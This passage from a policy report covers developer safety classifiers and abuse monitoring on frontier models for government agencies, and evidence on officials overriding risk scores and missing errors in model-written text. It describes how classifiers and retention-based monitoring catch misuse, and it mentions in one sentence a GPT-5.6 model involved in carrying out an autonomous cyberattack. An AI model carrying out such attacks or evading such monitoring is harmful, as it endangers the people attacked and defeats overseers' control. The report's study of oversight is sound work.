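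The classifier produced some false flags when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real Claude traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice but gave no error rates for real traffic.

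### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows the trade-off on a larger scale. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected users. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers routed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

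Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that one catastrophic misuse would be worse than a lot of annoyance. An August update reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions, such as those about symptoms and lab results. Biology requests that still trigger the classifier now go to Opus 5. Virology, toxicology and drug design remain largely off limits, and users who do even routine cybersecurity work on the newer Fable 5.2 can expect frequent switches.

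According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said the switch happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. Neither this flag rate nor the 85% reduction shows what share of the flagged sessions were harmless or how many dangerous requests got through. An agency could get part of the answer by running a few hundred of its own past tasks through the model and counting the switches.

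A disability claim based on chemical exposure could easily contain toxicology reports. If one of them triggers the classifier, a weaker model writes the summary. Claude's apps notify the user and show which model wrote the answer. An agency that connects its own software to the model has to set up the switch to the weaker model itself. If it doesn't, the service returns an ordinary success code with a note that the model stopped, and badly written software could put an empty summary in the file.

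The switch also complicates the testing US agencies must do before deployment. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the tasks its safeguards diverted had a 17.6% pass rate, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. But an agency that tests the tool on knee claims and then uses it on chemical exposure claims could be relying on a model it never tested.

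### Who sees a flag on a government network

OpenAI by default keeps logs of ordinary business customers' API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these can include prompts and answers. Many agencies and regulated firms want zero data retention instead, under which the developer checks each exchange automatically and then discards it.

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, with exceptions for some eligible customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days because some attacks only show up across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open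 it, and the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer can't alter.

This arrangement is awkward for a benefits office, since a flag could mean that a company employee reads a veteran's medical records. Both developers have since designed ways to look for patterns without reading the customer's text:

- With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the content stays on the customer's systems or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer holds. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only its category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).
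- With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the logs can sit in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse and sends flags directly to the customer's staff, with no Anthropic employee required to review them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic planned to make it broadly available in autumn 2026.

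Both companies' privacy promises have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review even under zero retention, which a police unit handling such evidence would need to know. If OpenAI needs to investigate a severe risk, it can also withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models, with written notice, and staff may then read flagged content.

A developer may be unable to see how its model is used on classified networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon deploys its model, it cannot see how the model is used or shut it down. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the government was arguing that the company could interfere with military operations. Even so, classification alone would keep flagged text from employees without a security clearance. A classifier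 installed with the model could still block requests, but someone in the government would have to read the flags.

Contract terms can limit the developer further. The GSA clause on federal purchases of language models overrides conflicting terms of service, so a developer can't rely on its standard terms to keep an agency's prompts. The June draft of the clause defined government data as everything the government submits to the model and everything it generates in return, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The March draft would also have restricted the classifiers by prohibiting some refusals based on the vendor's own policies, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and would have let the government use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". The June draft retreated from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

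### Developer monitoring or agency control

The main reason to let the developer monitor requests is that it can see activity across customers. If someone steals logins from three agencies and uses each to send a small part of an attack, each agency sees a few odd requests from a real employee's account, but the developer could connect them. The developer also knows which jailbreaks are currently circulating. Danger can also come from the model itself. Kelley notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies weeks after one of them was involved in carrying out an autonomous cyberattack.

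One argument for having the agency review flags, rather than the developer, is that the agency knows what its staff are supposed to be doing. A weapons physicist at a national laboratory asks questions that would be alarming from almost anyone else, and a colleague can quickly clear the flag. A developer that sees only the label "nuclear, severe" might suspend the account and stop legitimate work. The agency also has legal duties over the records, and its leaders answer to Congress or Parliament for how it uses them. It's reasonable to object to a private company deciding which lawful government tasks a model may perform.

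However, agency control takes staff time. In the words of Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". An office that can't keep up with its fraud flags probably won't keep up with these alerts either.

The best arrangement for most civilian offices seems to be for the developer to run the detection and the agency to read the content. This protects the records and still allows someone to look for patterns over time. Its weakness is misuse by the agency itself. If officials used a model for unlawful surveillance, Anthropic's design would send the flags to their own colleagues. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity, but without the text it would struggle to tell an unlawful search from a proper investigation. An inspector general, who audits a federal agency from within but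 independently of its managers, could read both the flags and the logs if the agency keeps them long enough for an audit.

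## How often do officials overrule a risk score, and are they right to?

Officials can accept or override a risk score. Overrides are easy to count, so the override rate is often the only published figure about how officials review scores, but as with hospital alerts, it proves little by itself.

Officials with the same override rate can make decisions more or less accurate. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 of them wrong. An official who overrides exactly those 50 corrects every error. Another who overrides 50 claims at random corrects only two or three errors and introduces about 47, leaving roughly 95. Both have an override rate of 5%. A colleague who accepts every score without looking leaves 50 errors, which is worse than the first official but better than the second.

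A low override rate could mean that the score is good or that officials are inattentive. Someone has to check the outcomes of the cases where officials overruled the score to tell which.

### Spain's domestic violence score

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a standard form, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. By January 2025, the police had made more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the current rules.

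The officer is supposed to check whether the risk level fits the case. They may raise it if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture, but they are not allowed to lower it.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers left the risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, concluded that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. It also cited a suggestion that officers question the score less when they have more work.

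The 95% figure is weaker evidence than its frequent use suggests. Eticas took it from a 2014 study, as did AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law repeats it alongside killings from 2010 to 2022, and Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, attributes much the same figure to external audits. These sources all seem to be repeating one old number, and Spain has since changed the form and the rules. The rule against lowering a level also keeps the override rate down, because officers who think a level is too high can't change it.

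Some risk scores that officials accepted were badly wrong. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports on Lobna Hemid, whose husband was arrested in Madrid in 2022. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions about the case, and the VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. In a sample of 98 women killed between 2010 and 2022, VioGén had rated 55 at negligible or low risk, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law.

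That means the score missed more than half of the killings in the sample, but it may still have been useful. Suppose 80% of the women assessed were in the two lowest levels. The other 20% would then account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman in the higher levels would have been about three times as likely to be killed as a woman in the lower ones. Officers could still have saved lives by raising the right scores, but with so many women in the lower levels, they would have needed a way to tell which scores to raise.

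The 95% figure also doesn't show whether officers chose well when they raised a level. It would help to know if the women they moved up were attacked more often than those they left at the original level, but even that would be hard to interpret, because a higher level brings more protection, which may prevent attacks.

The 2025 rules removed the lowest level, "not appreciated", partly because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. Under the rules, officers should also check the answers against several sources, such as witnesses and documents, and leave as few as possible at "not known". They have up to 72 hours to complete the final version of the first assessment. This checking could matter more than the power to override, because a careful officer can correct a wrong answer before the formula uses it. Such corrections don't appear in the records as overrides, so the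 override rate leaves out some of the officers' best work.

### Catalonia's prison score

Prison staff in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide on matters such as temporary leave and parole. Euronews (2024) reported that it estimates the risk of five outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm, and affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. Psychologists, social workers and other staff enter the risk factors. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the resulting risk level fits the information about the inmate.

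An official in the Catalan justice department estimated that the validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The estimate has no stated period or sample.

The available accuracy figures show that RisCanvi's estimate is a weak guide to whether an inmate will reoffend. An official report from 2014 gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%, and a later study found that 82% of the inmates RisCanvi flagged as medium or high risk did not reoffend. Together, these figures imply that about 11% of all the inmates reoffended. Among 1,000 inmates, RisCanvi would have flagged 467, and 383 of them would not have reoffended.

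If validators changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings, at least 333 false alarms would remain, even if every change corrected a false alarm. But agreeing with the rating could still be reasonable in most of those cases. About 18% of the flagged inmates reoffended, compared with about 5% of the others, so the flagged group was riskier, and a validator usually cannot know which flagged inmates will not reoffend.

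RisCanvi has changed since 2014, and its typical mistake may have changed too. Martínez Cristóbal reports that a 2024 audit by the company Dribia Data Research found the system had been set up to avoid false alarms. The full version missed about 72% of the inmates who went on to reoffend violently, and the short screening version missed about 84%. A validator would do the most good under those settings by raising some low ratings, whereas the 2014 settings would have produced far more false alarms to correct. An agreement rate of 95% doesn't show, on its own, whether validators are correcting the system's typical mistake.

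An override rate also leaves out people without a valid score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time. Either staff had not done one or it had expired after six months.

Martínez Cristóbal concludes from VioGén and RisCanvi that the EU's requirement of human oversight is ineffective in practice, but the evidence does not establish this. The rates at which officials agreed with the scores don't measure how often they accepted a score they should have rejected, and the AI Act's duties for such systems do not yet apply.

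### When only disagreement needs a reason

Poland introduced a scoring system for unemployed people in 2014. A computer used their answers to questions to place them in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. A clerk was supposed to check that the profile suited the person and could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Its explanations included lack of time, fear of having to justify the change to a supervisor, and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the system the following year.

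The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends what officials should do with people facing immigration enforcement. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained, officials have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but don't have to explain why they accept one. The Home Office has said that an official considers every recommendation.

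A rule that officials must explain why they overrule a recommendation, but not why they accept one, makes disagreeing slower than agreeing. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and has doubts about six. At ten minutes per explanation, acting on those doubts takes an hour, while accepting the recommendations takes a few clicks. The rule has a legitimate purpose, because managers need to know why officials depart from a system that is supposed to treat people consistently. But it produces no record of why officials agreed, which managers would need to detect rubber-stamping.

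Martínez Cristóbal says the same is true of VioGén, where officers have to write a further report if they disagree with the score. The article also mentions blame, since an official who wrongly overrides a score is held personally responsible, while one who followed it can point to the procedure.

This explanation is plausible for Polish clerks but less convincing for VioGén. An officer who raises a woman's risk level is unlikely to be blamed for protecting her too much, so fear of blame should lead to more overrides there. Workload or trust in the score may explain the old 95% figure better. Experience in the US also suggests that overrides can be common even when officials must justify them.

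### What happened after 27,480 overrides

US federal probation officers supervise people who have been released from prison or sentenced to probation. They use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which adds up points for 15 risk factors and places each person in one of four risk levels. Officers are supposed to check whether the level reflects the person's risk of reoffending. If they override the level at their own discretion, they must justify the change in writing and a supervisor must approve it.

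Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode 10.6% of the risk levels, nearly always to a higher one. Just over half of the overrides followed a policy for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. Officers overrode the level at their own discretion in 5.1% of all cases, very close to the override rate reported for VioGén.

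The study compared how well the original and changed risk levels predicted rearrest within two years. Its main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Reason for the override | People | Rearrested within two years | AUC of original level | AUC of changed level |
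|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The policy on sex offences caused most of the decline in predictive accuracy. It put nearly everyone it affected in the top level, so their risk level no longer distinguished between them. Officers' discretionary overrides also made prediction worse, but only slightly. Nearly all the people these overrides placed in the second-lowest level had been moved up from the lowest. Of those placed there, 7.6% were rearrested, about the same rate as for people the tool had originally put in the lowest level.

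One reason may be double counting. Officers most often justified discretionary overrides by citing substance abuse, which the tool already includes. An override is more likely to help if it is based on information missing from the score, as the Spanish rules call for.

Two things make the result less damning. First, closer supervision might have prevented some rearrests, in which case the officers were right about the risk and reduced it. Cohen and colleagues reject this because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% both before and after the levels changed. But both rates cover the same people and the same outcomes, sorted into different groups, so they would match whether or not supervision worked. Second, the study counted any new arrest except those for technical violations, but an officer might reasonably watch someone more closely because of a small chance of a very serious crime.

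Still, the finding fits earlier research. Several Canadian studies that Cohen and colleagues review found that overrides reduced accuracy, including one in which officers lowered more risk levels than they raised. A study of 11,008 young people in Ohio found a small drop in accuracy that could have been due to chance. None of the studies Cohen and colleagues describe found that overrides clearly improved prediction.

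### Judges and risk scores

Courts have provided some of the best evidence on overrides because many assign cases to judges more or less at random, which allows fair comparisons between them. But overrides are still hard to evaluate, because when a judge detains a defendant whom the score rated as safe, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 study of bail decisions by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, compared each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, so the researchers used the outcomes of those releases to help estimate what would have happened to similar jailed defendants if they had been released. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides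 were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. An average across all the judges would not have shown that some did better. Within the same agency, human judgment can improve or worsen decisions, depending on who gets the case.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and the judge is supposed to consider it together with the rest of the case. The judge received the assessment in about half of the cases, chosen effectively at random. In the first published analysis, which covered 1,891 cases, providing the assessment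 had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a 2025 follow-up analysis, found that the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's. Decisions made by a large language model, Llama 3, were also worse than the judge's. Today's frontier models far surpass Llama 3, so that result is weak evidence about current systems.

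The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether judges do better than the score. They covered different courts, tools and decisions, and an agency can't assume either result applies to its own staff.

In sentencing, it is also hard to say what counts as a correct override. Virginia gave judges a score to identify low-risk people convicted of nonviolent offences who could avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded to the score but often departed from it, especially by being lenient to young defendants, whom the score tends to rate as risky because young people reoffend more. They found no detectable reduction in crime or imprisonment. In their simulations, following the score strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

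Many judges think young people are less to blame for what they do, and a score for reoffending doesn't measure blame. A judge with this view may be lenient to a 19-year-old with a high score, which looks like an error if the only goal is to predict crime. An agency has to settle whether officials may pursue aims the score leaves out before it can decide whether their overrides are right.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can check every answer, but the reviewers are usually less experienced than officials. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict what would happen to real defendants if a court released them before trial. People who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but still did worse than the score alone. They could not reliably tell when the score was right. They also departed from it in ways that raised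 the predicted risk of Black defendants and lowered that of white defendants.

Online workers are poor substitutes for officials in studies of risk scores. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found that students and professionals in relevant fields predicted reoffending more accurately than online workers in an experiment with a version of the RisCanvi risk assessment tool. The professionals did not want a fully automated system, but thought a score could help with training and with double-checking difficult cases.

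### When the score itself was wrong

If most overrides make decisions worse, an agency could forbid them. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) come close to recommending this in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*. They argue that when a system clearly outperforms people at a task, the people should be "effectively barred from interfering with the machine's outputs" and should do the parts of the work they are better at.

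The probation data support that argument as long as the tool works as designed. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows what can happen when it doesn't. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has combined hundreds of pieces of administrative data about the family into one risk score. The staff were supposed to consider both the score and what the caller told them, and the county's guidelines strongly encouraged them to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

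A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so it showed staff some wrong scores. Staff didn't know about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when a supervisor had to approve the override, so they partly made up for the fault.

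They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, where the data were correct, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out. An official who sees only a score or a summary would have nothing to compare it with.

Hotline staff also disagreed with the tool much more often than Spanish police did with VioGén. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that they departed from its scores about a third of the time, based on research at Carnegie Mellon University. That research, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, covered four years of decisions and found that if the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. This shows that people can change a system's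 effect on a whole population, which an individual override rarely reveals. It doesn't prove that staff decisions protected children better, since a smaller gap could come from missing more real abuse in one group. The county has since rebuilt the tool.

A ban on overrides might improve ordinary decisions slightly but make a rare failure much worse. The right choice depends partly on whether the agency has another way to notice that the scores have gone wrong.

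### When nobody really checked the flag

Three welfare scandals show how much harm flags can do when human review is missing or empty. All three systems are now history.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants reported with employers' records and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. Staff were supposed to determine whether a discrepancy was an honest mistake, a mistake by the employer or a deliberate lie, but in many cases the agency left that step to the software. MiDAS sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

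The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. Of the 22,427 that the software had made alone, 93% were wrong. Staff had been involved in some way in another 31,206, and 44% of those, about 13,700, were still wrong. Staff may have handled a different mix of cases, so the gap between the two error rates doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

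In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model to assign risk scores to childcare benefit applications. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials were supposed to check the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they were not told why an application had scored highly, according to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International. An official who knows only that an application scored highly will probably look for something wrong with it, and most long forms contain a missing signature or a small mistake.

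Such mistakes had extreme consequences because the authority interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit, even for a minor error. The wider affair affected tens of thousands of families, and many fell into serious debt. The model was only part of the cause. Officials also wrongly treated parents as fraudsters on other grounds, and courts upheld the repayment rule for years. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority no longer uses the model, and the state has been compensating the parents.

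Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule and no AI. It started as a pilot in 2015 and compared the income that people on benefits had reported every two weeks with the annual income in their tax records. Before Robodebt, an official was supposed to investigate when the two didn't match, for example by asking the employer for pay records. The scheme removed most of that work and made the recipient disprove the debt.

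If the recipient couldn't, the system divided the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the rest. They correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 each fortnight they were on benefits, and to owe money. An official could have seen the mistake from a single payslip showing when the job ended.

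Zerilli and colleagues call Robodebt "the clearest international example of how not to automate public functions". The Australian government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In November 2019, it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful and stopped relying on income averaging alone. In 2020, it promised to refund A$721 million.

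## Do people catch errors in text that a language model has written?

A model's summary of a veteran's 600-page file is harder to doubt than a risk score. A score can only be too high or too low, so a reviewer who doubts it knows how it could be wrong. If the summary leaves out a surgeon's note from 2009, the remaining text still reads coherently and looks complete.

Government officials, including auditors, already rely on AI to process text. The VA's inspector general has been using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents for its audits of healthcare facilities, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026).

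*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the policing paper, points out that a text can mislead even when every statement in it is true. It may omit relevant evidence, give some evidence too much weight, or connect correct facts with bad reasoning.

The paper also attributes missed errors to fluent writing. A well-argued memo from a colleague is some evidence that the colleague thought carefully, but a model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. The paper cites experiments with nearly 77,000 people in which the training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But a tool that summarises files isn't usually tuned to persuade, so the result may not apply to it.

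Fluent text may plausibly make reviewers miss more errors, but there is little direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this. *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* (2026), an analysis of almost 10,000 interactions with Claude, found that people questioned and fact-checked the output less when it looked polished, though some may have done so because the work was good.

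Fluent writing may make people more likely to follow bad advice, but it can't be the whole cause, because people also follow bad advice that contains no prose. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

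### Saved time and full scrutiny

The policing paper objects to human review because a proper check takes the time the model was supposed to save. This problem is easiest to see in work that combines many sources. Suppose a model turns forty witness statements into one account of a riot. To find a mistake, an analyst would have to read all forty statements, unless they already knew the right account and so didn't need the model.

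The paper recommends that police pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers can describe how the models behave on particular policing tasks, and that police build narrow tools instead where they can.

How large the conflict is in the knee claim depends on which errors the official wants to find. Suppose the official would need six hours to summarise the veteran's file unaided: five to read it, at half a minute a page, and one to write the summary. If the model's summary gives a page number for each of its forty statements, looking them up might take two minutes each.

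| What the official checks | Time | Saved | Invented date | Missing surgeon's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 6 hours | Missed | Missed |
| The forty page references | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | Found | Missed |
| The whole file | 5 hours | 1 hour | Found | Found, if the official sees why it matters |

Looking up the references keeps more than three quarters of the saving, but finding the surgeon's note uses up five of the six hours.

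Quick checks also establish only what they test. The paper cites a study of model-written code, which a program can test in seconds. Code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use. Reviewers may also be least careful with the output that most needs scrutiny. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

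According to the paper, an agency can't reserve thorough checking for texts where mistakes would be serious, because nobody can tell in advance which texts those are. For example, an officer may have a model summarise an incident just for the files, and months later a supervisor may read the summary to decide whether a child needs protection. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution with police records, though it applies less to a document with one known use, such as a draft reply to a complaint.

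The paper also includes little about how well people do the work without a model. An official who reads 600 pages at half a minute each will sometimes miss the surgeon's note too. An agency choosing a tool needs to know whether officials make fewer mistakes with it than without it, which the argument about time doesn't show.

### One number and one table

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 online workers in the US whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from a table in a company's greenhouse gas emissions report was correct. The task should have been easy, since participants could see the table and the rules for a correct answer were at the bottom of the screen. None of them took part as officials.

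The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made on the same material. Each participant saw ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Participants caught 82% of the errors where a digit was wrong, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or row, and only 31% of those that required understanding the rules to spot, such as which emissions count towards a company's total.

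Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. That is a low score, since someone who rejected all seven without looking would have scored 57%. Nearly four in five misjudged the figure in one table, which was correct for a technical reason.

Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click. This small extra task made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. They missed more errors as a result, but their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% for those who only had to click). In a benefits office that would still be worse overall, because doubting a correct figure takes up a couple of minutes, while a missed error ends up in a decision about somebody's benefits.

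Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of people made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small and too unlikely. It also didn't matter whether the AI had been right or wrong on the first three tables. People who had said a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

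A claims processor knows the rules of the job, so would probably do better than 31% on errors of that kind. But more than half the figures in the experiment were wrong, and people tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare. A good summarising tool might get one statement in fifty wrong, so officials could well do worse than these participants at catching simple mistakes.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

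Most of the experiments on experts are medical. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

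About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed advice had errors in only three of the six cases, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large.

The course therefore didn't fully protect the doctors from the model's errors, but we can't tell from the trial whether it helped, because every doctor had taken it. There was also no group working without the model, so some of the doctors might have got the same cases wrong on their own. The model in the trial was seriously wrong half the time, and no agency would keep a tool with that error rate.

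A warning can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small.

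A pilot at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, is closer to summarising a file. A tool wrote summaries of 100 hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors who later read the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI ones. If the junior doctors had been catching the errors, they should have edited the AI summaries more. An office that measured quality by the amount of editing would have concluded that the AI summaries were better.

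### Better on average, worse when the model is wrong

In several trials, people with a model did better than people without one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a model's help. The doctors saw the model's answer and the guideline and textbook passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

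When doctors answered the questions again with help from the model, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the source passages seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random. Still, a doctor could easily take a passage about the right disease as proof of the model's answer when it doesn't prove it.

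This weakens the case for page references in the knee summary. Suppose the summary gives a date for the injury and cites page 212, which contains that date but is about the other knee. An official who turns to page 212 and sees the date will probably mark it as correct and be more confident in it than before. The check works only if the official reads enough of the page to see what the date refers to.

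Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) counted over-reliance more fairly in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and some without any aids. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of the assisted consultations and 62.3% of the unassisted ones. The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors, so the researchers could see how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestions.

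When the AI was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Much of what looks like blind trust may therefore come from hard cases that mislead both people and models. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Doctors who use a model can do better on average than unaided doctors without improving on the model. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, the assisted doctors were no more accurate than the model alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a model, either consulting it first or using it for a second opinion. Both approaches worked better than using conventional resources, but working together was not clearly better than the model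 alone, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026).

None of these doctors took part as government officials, but the trials suggest that an agency whose officials use a model may make fewer mistakes overall, with a larger share of the remaining mistakes coming from the model.

### When the model writes better than the reviewer

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a Yale experiment in which a stronger model did not lead to better finished work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly recruited online, did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. No officials took part. Some participants worked without a model, and the others each had one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay.

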